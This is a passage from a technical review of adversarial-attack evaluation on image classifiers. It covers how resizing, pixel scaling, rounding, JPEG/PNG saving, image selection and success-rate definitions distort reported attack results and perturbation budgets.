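An earlier experiment suggests how many clean errors direct feeding might cause. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, also began with 5,000 images that all their networks labelled correctly. They enlarged each image by a random amount of up to about 10% and added a black border. Without any attack, accuracy fell by 0.7 to 2.7 points across four networks, or 1.5 on average. If direct feeding causes a similar number of clean errors, they could account for most of the 1.63 points. Their contribution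 would be smaller if the attack also fools the network on many of the same images. Measuring each target's accuracy on the unmodified images, fed in directly, would show how many clean errors there are and would take one forward pass per image.

### Why one effect is small and the other sevenfold

The largest difference between the two experiments is the size of the original image. Sitawarin and colleagues' sevenfold increase comes from photographs of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, and plain bilinear interpolation does not use most of those pixels. When they rescaled images from 256 to 224 pixels, the distance rose only from 3.6 to between 3.9 and 5.1. Transfer experiments usually start from images close to the network's own input size.

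The effect of changing discarded pixels on the measured size of a perturbation also depends on the norm. Li and colleagues used an ℓ∞ budget, which limits each pixel separately, so changing discarded pixels within that limit doesn't reduce how much the other pixels can change. Sitawarin and colleagues measured ℓ2 distance, which increases with every changed pixel.

In a query attack, the attacker searches for a perturbation using the target's outputs, so random changes that the preprocessing removes give the attacker no information about the network. In a transfer attack, the target's preprocessing can damage the finished perturbation but can't interfere with the search, which uses a different model.

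Finally, the success rate and the distance measure different things. A success rate of 13.84% cannot fall by more than 13.84 points, whereas the distance has no such limit. If the preprocessing weakens a perturbation slightly, only images that barely fooled the classifier will change back to the correct label, but a minimum-norm attack has to compensate on every image.

Preprocessing can matter much more when the attacker doesn't know where the crop will fall. In face recognition, a separate program called a face detector finds the face and crops the photograph around it. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) attacked 3,000 celebrity photographs of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, using seven face detectors with the same recognition network. When the attack and the target system used the same detector, the success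 rate was at least 99%. When one used MediaPipe and the other OpenCV, the LowKey attack's success rate was 95% in one arrangement and 22% when the detectors were swapped.

Changing the interpolation rule had little effect in the same study, even though the images shrank greatly. Croft and colleagues applied antialiasing where the method allowed it, so this result doesn't show what would happen with rules that skip most of the pixels. When they computed the perturbation over several croppings and interpolation rules at once, its success against unfamiliar preprocessing improved by up to 27%.

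### Rescaling by one pixel

Xie and colleagues found a much larger effect from a far smaller change. They attacked networks using 500 images of 330 × 330 pixels, enlarged the adversarial images to 331 × 331 and classified them again. The table gives the accuracy of Inception-v3.

| Attack | Before enlarging | After enlarging |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 2.6% | 97.8% |
| DeepFool | 2.6% | 99.4% |
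| FGSM, ε = 2/255 | 30.8% | 56.2% |
| FGSM, ε = 10/255 | 36.4% | 51.0% |

Resizing an image by a single pixel changes the alignment of the whole image. With bilinear interpolation, the new pixels line up with the old ones at the left edge and gradually drift out of alignment towards the right. In the middle, each new pixel falls halfway between two old ones, so interpolation largely averages out a fine pattern. By the right edge, the pattern has moved by a whole pixel relative to the network's grid.

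Shifting an image by one pixel can also be enough to break an attack. In another test, Xie and colleagues placed the 330-pixel image in one corner of a 331-pixel frame. They computed each perturbation to fool the classifier with the image in three of the corners, then tested it in the fourth. Inception-v3's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 70.2% against the Carlini–Wagner attack and from 0.9% to 97.2% against DeepFool.

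Xie and colleagues argue that iterated attacks fit the target network too closely for their perturbations to survive small changes. Another possible explanation is that Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool are also minimum-norm attacks, so their images lie just past the point where the label changes, and almost any disturbance can restore the original label. FGSM uses its whole perturbation budget and is less fragile. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it included no iterated attack with a fixed budget. Li and colleagues did test one, though on other networks, and preprocessing undid only 12% of its successes.

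### From defence to attack ingredient

Xie and colleagues used this fragility as a defence. Before classifying an image, their system enlarged it from 299 pixels to a random size of up to 330 and placed it at a random position in a frame of 331 × 331. This gives 12,528 possible versions of each image, and the attacker can't know which one the network will receive. An adversarially trained network with these random steps came second among 107 entries in a 2017 defence competition, while the same kind of network without them came 56th.

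The defence was weaker against an attacker who expected it. Under Carlini–Wagner, Inception-v3 was 96.9% accurate when the attacker ignored the defence, but accuracy fell to 62.9% when the attacker computed each perturbation to work on 21 of the possible versions. Against FGSM with ε = 10/255, it fell to 32.8%, barely higher than without the defence. Sitawarin and colleagues, reviewing later work, describe preprocessing defences in general as largely ineffective against white-box attackers.

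Several of the same researchers also used these random steps in their 2018 input-diversity attack. The attacker uses a different linear map M for each gradient calculation on the surrogate, so a pattern that works under only one M doesn't build up. The patterns that remain are more likely to work under whatever M the target uses.

In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) describe input diversity as a near-default part of transfer attacks and show that it can make them less successful. They used 1,000 ImageNet images, ε = 16/255 and four target networks. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, applying input diversity at every iteration raised the average success rate by 14.9 percentage points. With an adversarially trained surrogate, it lowered the rate from 76.0% to 65.7%. This was still higher than the ordinary surrogate's rate of about 59%.

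Jiang and Chen suggest that this happens because random resizing pushes the gradient off course for every surrogate but also averages out noise in it. In their explanation, ordinary networks have noisy gradients and gain more than they lose, whereas adversarially trained networks have little noise to remove. The effect almost disappeared on CIFAR-100, a set of small images. Anyone who leaves input diversity on by default when testing a defence can weaken the attack and make the defence look better.

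### Attacks on the resizer itself

An ordinary query attack wastes effort on pixels that rescaling ignores. An image-scaling attack takes advantage of them. The attacker starts with a large photograph S and a small picture T of something else, and looks for the smallest change Δ such that

M(S + Δ) ≈ T

Nearest-neighbour interpolation from 1,024 to 224 pixels uses only 4.8% of the photograph's pixels, and plain bilinear interpolation uses about 19%. An attacker can drastically change only those pixels, so that a person still sees the original photograph at full size but the network receives a different image chosen by the attacker.

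*Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, an early paper on the method, set out this goal in 2017. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, stress that an image-scaling attack differs from an adversarial example because it does not depend on the network. The network may label T correctly, so making it more robust would not help. The attacker needs to know only the rescaling method and the final size.

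The attack relies on rescaling that ignores some pixels, so methods that use every pixel largely prevent it. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) tested hidden pictures designed for an Inception network. They almost always worked with TensorFlow's default resizing and almost never with antialiasing turned on. VGG, which takes images of a different size, rarely recognised the hidden picture, but the attack made it worse at recognising the visible one.

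The changed pixels also lie at regular intervals, which leaves traces that software can find. Quiring and colleagues detected 99–100% of attacks that replaced the whole image, but attacks that changed only a small area were harder to detect.

An attack can exploit the resizer and the network together. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2022) describes a decision-based attack of this kind and reports that most defences against image-scaling attacks fail against it. One reason may be that the attack only has to change the downscaled image enough to fool the classifier, not turn it into a picture of something else.

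### Different images with identical inputs

Rescaling can also entirely remove a visible change before the image reaches the network. When an image shrinks, M has more columns than rows, so some nonzero perturbations satisfy Mδ = 0. The one-pixel checkerboard is an example when a program averages 2 × 2 blocks. In general, the exact solutions contain fractions, but an 8-bit image can store only whole-number pixel values.

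Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, looked for solutions in whole numbers. Their targets were vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, but the calculation concerns only the resizer. When the usual antialiased bicubic method halves a row, it calculates each new pixel from eight old ones with the weights

−3, −9, 29, 111, 111, 29, −9, −3

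all divided by 256. Add the pattern 1, −3, 3, −1 to the middle four pixels, and the changes cancel:

29 × 1 − 111 × 3 + 111 × 3 − 29 × 1 = 0

The changes also cancel in neighbouring pixels of the resized image that use any of the same original pixels. The researchers could multiply the pattern's values to make it visible and repeat it over several rows. In one pair, the first image showed three marks and the second showed two, but the model received exactly the same numbers for both. The researchers confirmed 45 such pairs across three models, and none of their 147 control attempts produced one.

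If two images have different correct labels but are identical after preprocessing, any deterministic classifier must get at least one of them wrong. Training cannot prevent this, because preprocessing has already removed the information that distinguishes them.

The construction depends heavily on the ratio between the two sizes. Cakiroglu and colleagues could produce pairs for the 17 of 20 bicubic configurations that had whole-number ratios, and ruled out their construction for the other three. At a ratio of 1.5, the smallest suitable pattern away from the image's edges would need a change of more than 5 billion steps, but an 8-bit image allows only 255. Photographs rarely happen to have a whole-number ratio. For example, an image of the common ImageNet size, 500 × 375, shrinks by a factor of about 1.46. These exact collisions are therefore unlikely to affect ordinary attack experiments.

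### Whether to attack f or f∘t

Some researchers still test the network f alone, while others test the full system f∘t, which includes the preprocessing t. The 2026 transfer benchmark by Wang and colleagues uses images that are already 224 × 224 pixels, so in practice it tests f. Li and colleagues test f∘t because deployed classifiers usually include preprocessing.

Testing the network f alone can be a stricter test of robustness than testing f∘t, which includes the preprocessing t. After cropping and bilinear or nearest-neighbour rescaling, any perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget of ε is still within ε at the network's input. So if no perturbation of the prepared image within that budget fools f, no perturbation of the original photograph within the same budget fools f∘t. Robustness of f∘t doesn't imply robustness of f, because preprocessing may remove a perturbation that would have fooled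 f. Bicubic rescaling can amplify perturbations, so f must then be tested with a larger budget, up to about 1.56ε without antialiasing, to guarantee that f∘t is robust within ε.

Testing an attack on the network f alone overstates how well it works in practice, and can also favour the wrong attack. On the ResNet-18 with nearest-neighbour rescaling from 1,024 pixels, ordinary HopSkipJump needed a distance of 16.5. Sign-OPT, which is weaker against the network alone, needed only 5.8 once it accounted for the preprocessing. Sitawarin and colleagues conclude that getting the preprocessing right matters more than using a stronger attack.

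The main argument against testing f∘t is that there is no single t, so another team can't reproduce the result unless the paper specifies every preprocessing setting. Testing f avoids most of this variation because the attack starts from a prepared image that the researchers can publish. It also keeps later results comparable with the many earlier results from attacks on f.

Difficulty is a weaker reason not to attack through preprocessing, at least for white-box attacks. Rescaling and cropping are linear, so software can compute the gradient through them exactly with little extra computation. Query attacks don't have access to this gradient, so for researchers who test them, including preprocessing in the target changes the experiment.

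A sensible default is to choose what to attack based on what the study claims. Researchers studying what makes a network's gradients easy to exploit can attack f, as long as they state that ε applies to the preprocessed image. Researchers who claim that their attack threatens deployed systems should attack f∘t, starting from photographs of realistic size. For transfer attacks, they can test both by running the finished adversarial images through the target with and without its preprocessing. Doing the same with the clean images shows how many of the apparent successes came from the attack.

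## How the size of a perturbation is measured and saved

Whether an attack targets f or f∘t also affects what ε measures. A budget of 8/255 is ambiguous unless the paper states the scale of the pixel values, the norm and the point in the pipeline where the limit applies. For example, 8/255 allows a change 255 times larger when pixel values run from 0 to 1 than when they run from 0 to 255.

### One ε on several pixel scales

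Released networks differ in how their input pixel values are scaled. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) lists three scales for ImageNet networks, two of them for Inception-v3. PyTorch's normalisation adds a fourth. The table shows the effect of applying a perturbation limit of 8/255 directly to the network's input values. One step in the table is a change of 1 in an 8-bit pixel value.

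| Numbers the network receives | Example | Change allowed by 8/255 | Limit that allows 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 | Inception-v3 in the code for ZOO, a query attack | 8 steps | 0.031 |
| −1 to 1 | Inception-v3 in Keras | 4 steps | 0.063 |
| Mean subtracted, divided by standard deviation | ResNet-50 in torchvision | about 1.8 steps | 0.137 to 0.140 |
| 0 to 255, mean subtracted | VGG and ResNet in Keras | 0.03 steps | 8 |

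Torchvision's normalisation divides red values by 0.229, so a change of d in the picture becomes d/0.229 in the network's input. A limit of 8/255 after normalisation therefore allows red values in the picture to change by 0.229 × 8/255, or about 1.8/255. The scale from −1 to 1 is twice as wide as the scale from 0 to 1, so a limit of 16/255 on that scale allows a change of 8/255 in the picture.

A high success rate doesn't rule out this mistake. *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) reports fooling an undefended Inception-v3 on essentially all the images it had labelled correctly, with an average ℓ2 distance of 0.28 on the 0–1 scale. At the network's usual input size of 299 × 299 pixels, that equals changing about 5,100 of the 268,203 values by 1/255 each. An iterated white-box attack would therefore probably succeed even with a budget of 1.8/255. But in a transfer attack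 or a test of a defence, losing more than three-quarters of the budget could make the attack look weak or the defence look strong.

Clipping on the wrong scale causes the opposite error. Attack code often clips pixel values to between 0 and 1, but after torchvision's normalisation red values run from about −2.1 to 2.2. Only red values from 124 to 182 in the original picture fall between 0 and 1 after normalisation. Clipping would move all darker or brighter values to the ends of that range, some by more than 100 steps, and the network might mislabel the result even without an attack.

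When each colour has its own normalisation constants, a single limit can't be exactly right for all three. Petrov and Hospedales (2019), in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, had this problem with VGG networks because their attack libraries accepted only one minimum and one maximum for the whole image. They ran the attack on the normalised image, undid the normalisation and clipped the values to the range from 0 to 255. Then they clipped each value to within ε of the original, rounded it and tested the result. In this order, ε limits the change in the picture's pixel values, whatever scale the network uses.

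The scale still affected their attack settings. They list a step size of 1 for the iterated attack without distinguishing between VGG and Inception networks. On VGG's scale, a step of 1 changes a pixel value by one level. If they also used it on Inception's scale, each iteration changed a value by 127.5 levels, half the full range.

An attack that works on normalised values also assumes the attacker knows the normalisation constants. Bu and colleagues point out that several supposedly black-box attacks, including ZOO, call the target's normalisation code and so use more knowledge than their papers report.

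### Norms at different resolutions

If an attack changes every value in an image by the same amount s, the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation is

‖δ‖₂ = s√n

where n is three times the number of pixels. Going from 224 × 224 to 299 × 299 pixels multiplies this norm by 299/224, or 1.33. With s = 8/255, it rises from 12.2 to 16.2, although each value changes by the same amount as before. The ℓ∞ norm is 8/255 at both sizes.

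Dividing the ℓ2 norm by √n gives the root-mean-square change per value, which doesn't depend on the size of the image. Papers that compare ℓ2 distances across input sizes should also report the root-mean-square change.

Even when each value changes by the same amount, the larger image can be easier to attack. It gives the attacker 78% more values to change, and many small changes can add up to a large effect, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' weighted sum. How much the extra values help depends on the network's weights, so no choice of norm makes the two attacks fully comparable.

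### RobustBench's rule for ImageNet

RobustBench faced this problem when it added ImageNet, because the networks in its ranking differ in resolution and cropping. Croce and colleagues treat preprocessing as a design choice, like the architecture, and let each network keep its own. They apply ε = 4/255 under ℓ∞ to every network, whatever its input size, because an ℓ∞ budget limits each value separately. They acknowledge that this leaves the attacks' search spaces "not fully comparable".

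The same reasoning would not justify a fixed ℓ2 budget, which allows less change per value in a larger input.

The main alternative is to measure the perturbation in the original image, as Sitawarin and colleagues do. An altered photograph is then the same distance from the original whichever network receives it. Under RobustBench's rule, the pictures an attacker may use depend on each network's resizing and cropping. Measuring the change in the photograph also better reflects what a person would notice, since people see the photograph rather than the prepared input.

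But photographs vary in size, so the same ℓ2 budget allows about 2.4 times as much change per value in a 500 × 375 photograph as in one of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. Measuring the perturbation in the original photograph also has the drawbacks of testing f∘t, because the result depends on the rescaling code and is hard to compare with most earlier results.

RobustBench's rule is a reasonable compromise for ranking networks because it keeps each network in the condition its developers intended, and the ℓ∞ limit at least has the same meaning for every value. When a study attacks the full system f∘t, it should measure ε on the original image. A transfer study can more simply measure ε on the adversarial image before any target's preprocessing, because it already tests that same image on several targets.

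### What saving does to a pixel

Saving an image in an 8-bit format removes the fractions that attacks usually produce in its colour values. The table shows how two ways of removing the fraction affect a value that was 120 before the attack.

| Value after the attack | Rounded to nearest | Truncated |
|---|---|---|
| 120.4 | 120 | 120 |
| 120.6 | 121 | 120 |
| 119.7 | 120 | 119 |
| 127.9 | 128 | 127 |

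Rounding removes every change smaller than half a step. Truncation drops the fraction, so it removes every increase smaller than a full step but turns even the slightest decrease into a full step down. Truncating by mistake is easy because NumPy, the usual Python library for arrays, truncates when a program converts fractional values to 8-bit integers. According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers who convert their results to whole numbers typically truncate them.

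A budget written as a decimal can cause a further small error. For example, ε = 0.03 equals 7.65 steps, so a change that uses the whole budget rounds to 8 steps and exceeds the limit. Bu and colleagues found that the success rate of the single-step gradient-sign attack with ε = 0.3 (76.5 steps) differed by 0.03% before and after conversion. The difference disappeared when they used ε = 76/255.

### Attacks that rounding undoes

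Bu and colleagues tested 20 published tools on images before and after conversion to whole numbers, and 14 were less successful after conversion. The table shows five of the attacks, each tested on 100 ImageNet images.

| Attack | Target | Success before conversion | Success after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner (ℓ2) | Inception-v3 | 100% | 10% |
| DeepFool | ResNet-34 | 100% | 23% |
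| Boundary Attack | VGG-19 | 100% | 28% |
| Iterated gradient-sign | Inception-v3 | 100% | 100% |
| Iterated gradient-sign with momentum | Inception-v3 | 100% | 100% |

The targets differ, and each tool used its own conversion code, so small differences between rows mean little. But the three attacks that lost most of their success are all minimum-norm attacks, like those that Xie and colleagues undid by enlarging images by one pixel. The original gradient-sign code moves values by whole steps, so conversion removes none of the perturbation.

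In another of their tests, the iterated attack became just as fragile. Foolbox, a library of attack code, can follow the attack with a binary search that moves the adversarial image back towards the original until it barely fools the network. With this search turned on, the loss from conversion rose from 0% to 90%. The search makes the reported distance smaller, but the resulting image often no longer fools the network once it is saved.

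*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which introduced the Carlini–Wagner attack, already described the problem and reported only success measured after rounding. It predicted that rounding would slightly degrade the images and proposed repairing them by changing one pixel value at a time. Bu and colleagues' 10% comes from the released code with default settings. When they added the repair step in a test on handwritten digits, the attack succeeded considerably more often after rounding, and the perturbations did not grow.

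### Why truncation can look better than rounding

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DMS*, also ran Carlini–Wagner on Inception-v3. The attack succeeded on 24.6% of images after rounding to the nearest integer, but on 82.0% after truncation and 81.4% after rounding every fraction up.

This is probably because most of the changes were smaller than half a step. Rounding to the nearest step restores the original values. Truncation turns the tiny decreases into full steps and removes the tiny increases, while rounding up does the reverse. Either way, about half of the perturbation remains, and that half becomes much larger.

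The stronger perturbation increases the distance from the original. In a 299 × 299 image, lowering half of the values by one step gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.44. Zhang and colleagues report the same average distance for their attack when they converted the image only at the end. Their code may have truncated the values, although they call the conversion rounding. Rounding should have removed many of these small changes, yet the attack still succeeded on essentially every image.

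Rounding after each of 20 iterations reduced the average distance to 0.41, because later iterations could correct for the effects of earlier rounding. Adjusting each step's length to allow for rounding reduced it further, to 0.35.

Other methods choose whether to round each value up or down. *DMS* rounds a value up if the gradient indicates that increasing it helps the attack, and down otherwise. This raised Carlini–Wagner's success on Inception-v3 to 96.3%. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) also treats the choice between the two nearest whole numbers as part of the attack. Researchers who use such a method in a benchmark should report it, because the method uses the surrogate's or target's gradient again after the original attack has finished.

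### How much saving matters in transfer attacks

Wang and colleagues recommend saving adversarial images as PNG or JPG files before testing transfer, because attackers usually have to deliver their images as files. They note that several studies test floating-point images instead, but don't measure how much this changes the results.

Zhu and colleagues provide the closest measurements. They computed perturbations for 1,000 ImageNet images with 12 attacks, using Inception-v3 or Inception-v4 as the surrogate, and tested them on eight other networks. For every attack, the average success rates after rounding, truncating and rounding up were within 0.7 percentage points of each other. For example, the plain iterated attack with Inception-v3 averaged 17.4% after rounding and 17.8% after truncating. Their gradient-guided method had an average success rate about one percentage point higher than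 the simple methods.

These figures compare ways of saving an image, so they don't measure the loss relative to an unsaved one. The size of the perturbations is also uncertain, because Zhu and colleagues list a maximum of 0.3 for several attacks without giving the pixel scale. That would be 76.5 8-bit steps if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but only about 17 if they have been through torchvision's normalisation. The difference matters because larger perturbations survive rounding better.

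Arithmetic also suggests that rounding has a small effect at the usual budgets. Wang and colleagues' iterated attack takes ten steps of 1.6/255, so a value that moves in the same direction every time changes by 16/255, which needs no rounding. If one step goes the other way, the total change is 12.8/255, and if two do, it is 9.6/255. Rounding alters any possible total by at most 0.4/255, which is 2.5% of the budget. Li and colleagues' ℓ∞ attacks take steps of 1/255 within a budget of 8/255, so their perturbations need no rounding.

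This assumes that the clean image also has whole-number pixel values. If the program rescaled it in floating point, its values are fractional, and saving changes the image even without an attack. A fair test then saves and reloads the clean image too.

Wang and colleagues' advice is still worth following, even where it changes the success rate by less than a percentage point. Saving the images takes little time, and other teams can then test them on new targets. They can also subtract the original images from the saved ones and check the largest difference in steps, which would expose most of the scale errors described above.

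### PNG and JPEG

PNG and JPEG affect the saved values differently, though Wang and colleagues mention them as if either would do. PNG is lossless, so it preserves the values exactly once they are whole numbers. JPEG also breaks each block of 8 × 8 values into wave patterns and rounds the amount of each pattern, usually much more coarsely than to the nearest whole number.

Suppose the format rounds one of these amounts to the nearest multiple of 10, so the clean image's 52 is stored as 50. If the perturbation raises the amount to 54, the file still stores 50 and that part of the attack disappears. If the perturbation raises it to 56, the file stores 60, a larger change than the attacker made. Each pattern covers the whole block, so the rounding can alter all 64 values and push some of them beyond ε. Many programs also store colour at half the resolution of brightness, which averages out fine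 colour changes.

Some researchers use this loss as a defence. *Countering Adversarial Examples* (2021) redesigns the table of rounding intervals to remove perturbations, and tests it on ResNet-50 against the single-step attack at ε = 0.008, or about two pixel-value steps. *Protecting JPEG Images Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) reports that stronger compression restores more correct labels until it damages the picture so much that accuracy falls.

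PNG is the better default for a benchmark because it adds no further change. JPEG makes sense when the attack is meant to work on a website that compresses uploads. The paper should then report the quality setting and whether ε applies before or after compression. The clean images should be compressed in the same way.

### When floating-point results are legitimate

Zhang and colleagues argue that "an adversarial image is above all an image", because an attacker wants to publish it. This is a good reason to test saved files when a paper claims a practical threat, but many studies have a different purpose.

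Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of images that a network labels correctly under every perturbation in a given set. For an ℓ∞ budget, this set includes fractional changes to pixel values as well as whole-number ones. A network that withstands all of them also withstands every image with whole-number pixel values within the same budget, so this floating-point definition is stricter than one limited to such images. It suits RobustBench, which is designed to find a network's worst case.

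Most gradient attacks also need floating-point numbers while they run. The output of rounding stays constant and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the attack no direction. RobustBench excludes defences that rely on rounding their inputs because they can defeat standard attacks in this way without making the network much more robust. An attacker can avoid the problem by calculating the gradient without the rounding step and rounding the image afterwards.

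A paper must say whether its images can have fractional pixel values, because this can change the result of formal verification, which tries to prove that no perturbation within a budget can fool a network. Bu and colleagues tested one verification tool, MIPVerify, on 100 handwritten digits. It found adversarial examples for 42 of them, but none still fooled the network after the pixel values were converted to whole numbers. The 42 examples disprove a guarantee that covers fractional inputs, without showing that any ordinary image file would fool the network.

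## Which images are attacked and how success is counted

An attack's success rate depends on which images a researcher includes and which outcomes count as successes. Researchers who attack the same network with the same budget often differ on both.

### The 1,000 images from the 2017 competition

Many papers on transfer attacks use an "ImageNet-compatible" set of 1,000 pictures, each 299 × 299 pixels. Google Brain collected these pictures from outside ImageNet for a 2017 NeurIPS (then NIPS) competition that ran teams' attacks against other teams' defences. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that the organisers chose images that no public dataset had used, so that teams would be unlikely to overfit to a well-known dataset. The organisers labelled the images with a pretrained ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand.

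The 1,000 pictures were the development set, which teams received at the start to build and test their programs. The final ranking used a secret set of 5,000. Researchers later adopted the development set as a test set. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) and *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) both used it, as did Wang and colleagues (2026), who shrank the pictures to 224 × 224. The pictures were originally chosen because nobody knew them, but they are now among the most familiar in the field. A researcher who both tunes an attack and reports its results on them has no independent test.

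*SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing attacks with human viewers, rejects the set for other reasons. Some pictures have watermarks or look edited, and all have the same unrealistic dimensions. It also calls for targets that classify the original pictures easily, so that attackers don't get adversarial examples "for free".

Papers that each test 1,000 images may not use the same ones. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) drew 1,000 from ImageNet's validation images, keeping only those that all seven of its networks classified correctly. *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (2019) drew another 1,000, which it describes as "almost correctly classified by all the testing models".

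All three papers altered images with the single-step gradient-sign attack on Inception-v3, using ε = 16/255, and tested them on the same three adversarially trained networks. The table gives the percentage of altered images that each target network misclassified.

| Test images | Inception-v3 (ens3) | Inception-v3 (ens4) | Inception-ResNet-v2 (ens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation images, all correct at first | 11.3 | 10.9 | 4.8 |
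| Validation images, "almost" all correct | 10.5 | 10.0 | 4.5 |
| Competition images | 15.6 | 14.7 | 7.0 |

The rates on the competition images are 35–56% higher, a larger difference than chance would usually produce. Tuning can't explain it, because this attack has no settings apart from ε. The most likely cause is that the competition set includes images that these targets misclassify without any attack, but the competition images may also be easier to attack, or the code may have differed.

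### Two kinds of 5,000-image set

For RobustBench, Croce and colleagues drew 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images at random, because attacking all of them takes too much computation. They fixed the list, published the image IDs, and did not remove images that a network misclassifies. Li and colleagues also use 5,000 validation images, but only ones that every target classifies correctly. Xie and colleagues applied the same filter in 2018 because they considered it "less meaningful" to attack an image the network already gets wrong.

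The two sets are the same size, but before the attack every target has 100% accuracy on Li and colleagues' images and roughly its ordinary clean accuracy on RobustBench's.

### Three ways to count

Take N test images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, and let x'ᵢ be the attacked version of each. Write 1[...] for a term that equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The common measures are:

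- Misclassification among all images: E = (1/N) Σ 1[f(x'ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ]
- Misclassification among images first classified correctly: S = Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f(x'ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ] / Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ]
- Accuracy under attack: A = (1/N) Σ 1[f(x'ᵢ) = yᵢ] = 1 − E

Papers call both E and S the attack success rate. Wang and colleagues use E. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) uses S to separate the failures an attack causes from errors the detector already made. RobustBench reports A, as do Li and colleagues.

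Suppose a network has a clean accuracy of 76% and an attack fools it on half of the images it had right. S is 50%. If the other 24% of images stay wrong, E is 24 + 38 = 62%, and A is 38%. In general, for clean accuracy c,

E = 1 − c(1 − S)

An attack that does nothing scores 0% by S and 24% by E. The perturbation may also correct some images that were originally misclassified, which would bring E below 62%.

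One adversarially trained ResNet-18 on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 52.92% and an accuracy under attack of 25.31%. E is therefore 74.69%, but the attack fooled the network on only 52.2% of the images it had classified correctly. The formula is exact here because an image that the network misclassifies without any perturbation can't count towards its accuracy under attack.

E and S are equal when the classifier labels every original image correctly, so Dong and colleagues could define success as the misclassification rate without inflating it. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* used the same definition on the competition images, where E and S can differ.

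The difference matters most for defended networks, which often have low clean accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' results, the plain iterated attack from ResNet-50 has a success rate of 39.7% against an adversarially trained target and 7.5% against an ordinary vision transformer. Most of the successes against the defended network are probably images it misclassifies even without an attack, because the rate is almost the same for the single-step attack (40.0%) and the momentum attack (40.6%). The fivefold gap between the two targets therefore probably doesn't mean that the defended network is easier to fool. Suppose it gets 39% of the images wrong before any attack. The iterated attack then fools it on about 1% of the images it had right, and GRA, a much stronger attack with a listed rate of 49.7%, fools it on about 18%.

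The choice of measure can also change which of two targets appears more robust. If an attack lowers one network's accuracy from 80% to 40% and another's from 60% to 36%, the first has the higher accuracy under attack, but the attack succeeds on 50% of the images that network originally classified correctly, against 40% for the second. For two attacks on the same target and images, S and E give the same ranking as long as images misclassified before the attack stay misclassified, but the gap in E is c times the gap in S.

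The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) defines transfer success more strictly, counting an image only if it fools both the surrogate and the target. This can lower the transfer rate when the white-box attack is weak. Wang and colleagues' single-step images fooled the surrogate 49.2% of the time and VGG-16 54.6%, so by the survey's definition their success rate against VGG-16 can't exceed 49.2%.

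### Averages over several targets

Most papers summarise an attack by averaging its success over targets, and some include the surrogate in the average. *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* reports average success over seven networks of 24.0% for the single-step attack and 23.8% for the iterated attack. One of the seven is the surrogate, which the iterated attack fools 99.9% of the time. Over the other six networks, the single-step attack averages 16.9% and the iterated attack 11.1%. Wang and colleagues' averages also include the surrogate.

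An attack with a high average success rate can also barely affect one of its targets. In the 2017 competition, each attack's official score was its average E over the defences, and the organisers later calculated its rate against the defence that resisted it best. The winning attack averaged 78.2% but scored only 13.6% against its most resistant defence, while the runner-up averaged 77.7% and scored 34.1%. An attacker who doesn't know which defence the target uses might well prefer the runner-up.

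### How selection changes the result

Keeping only images that every target classifies correctly excludes errors that exist before any attack, but it also favours easy images. The filtered set can be no larger than the set of images the least accurate network classifies correctly. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021) applied this filter with seven networks ranging from AlexNet to a large vision transformer, and only 19,025 of the 50,000 validation images (38%) passed.

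Images that a network classifies confidently tend to be harder to attack. For each image, Ozbulak and colleagues divided the network's second-highest label probability by its highest, so a ratio near 1 means the network was almost undecided between the two labels. They also counted how many of the 42 possible surrogate–target pairs each attacked image transferred across. The correlation between the ratio and this count was 0.42 to 0.58, depending on the attack.

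Adding a target to the filter can therefore change the results for the existing ones. Suppose a network labels 800 images correctly, 600 of them confidently and 200 narrowly, and an attack fools it on 20% of the confident ones and 80% of the narrow ones. That makes 280 successes, or 35%. Then suppose a second target is added that misclassifies 150 of the 200 narrow images. The filter removes those 150, leaving 650 images. If the attack still fools the first network on 80% of the 50 remaining narrow images, it has 160 successes in total, and its success rate against that network falls to 24.6%.

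The images that remain after filtering still vary in difficulty. Ozbulak and colleagues added ordinary noise or changed the contrast, within the same limit they set for the attacks (38 steps out of 255). About half of the 19,025 images then got a wrong label from at least one network. Attacks transferred far more often on that half than on the other.

Preprocessing during selection also affects which images qualify. Croce and colleagues found that different versions of PyTorch and torchvision changed a network's clean accuracy by up to 0.16 percentage points on their 5,000 images, a net change of eight images. They suspect that small differences in functions such as resizing are the cause. Two teams that apply the same filter to the same checkpoints can therefore select different sets. Publishing a list of filenames fixes the set, but another team's code may still preprocess some of those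 images differently, so that they are misclassified before the attack begins.

### Why Li and colleagues report accuracy

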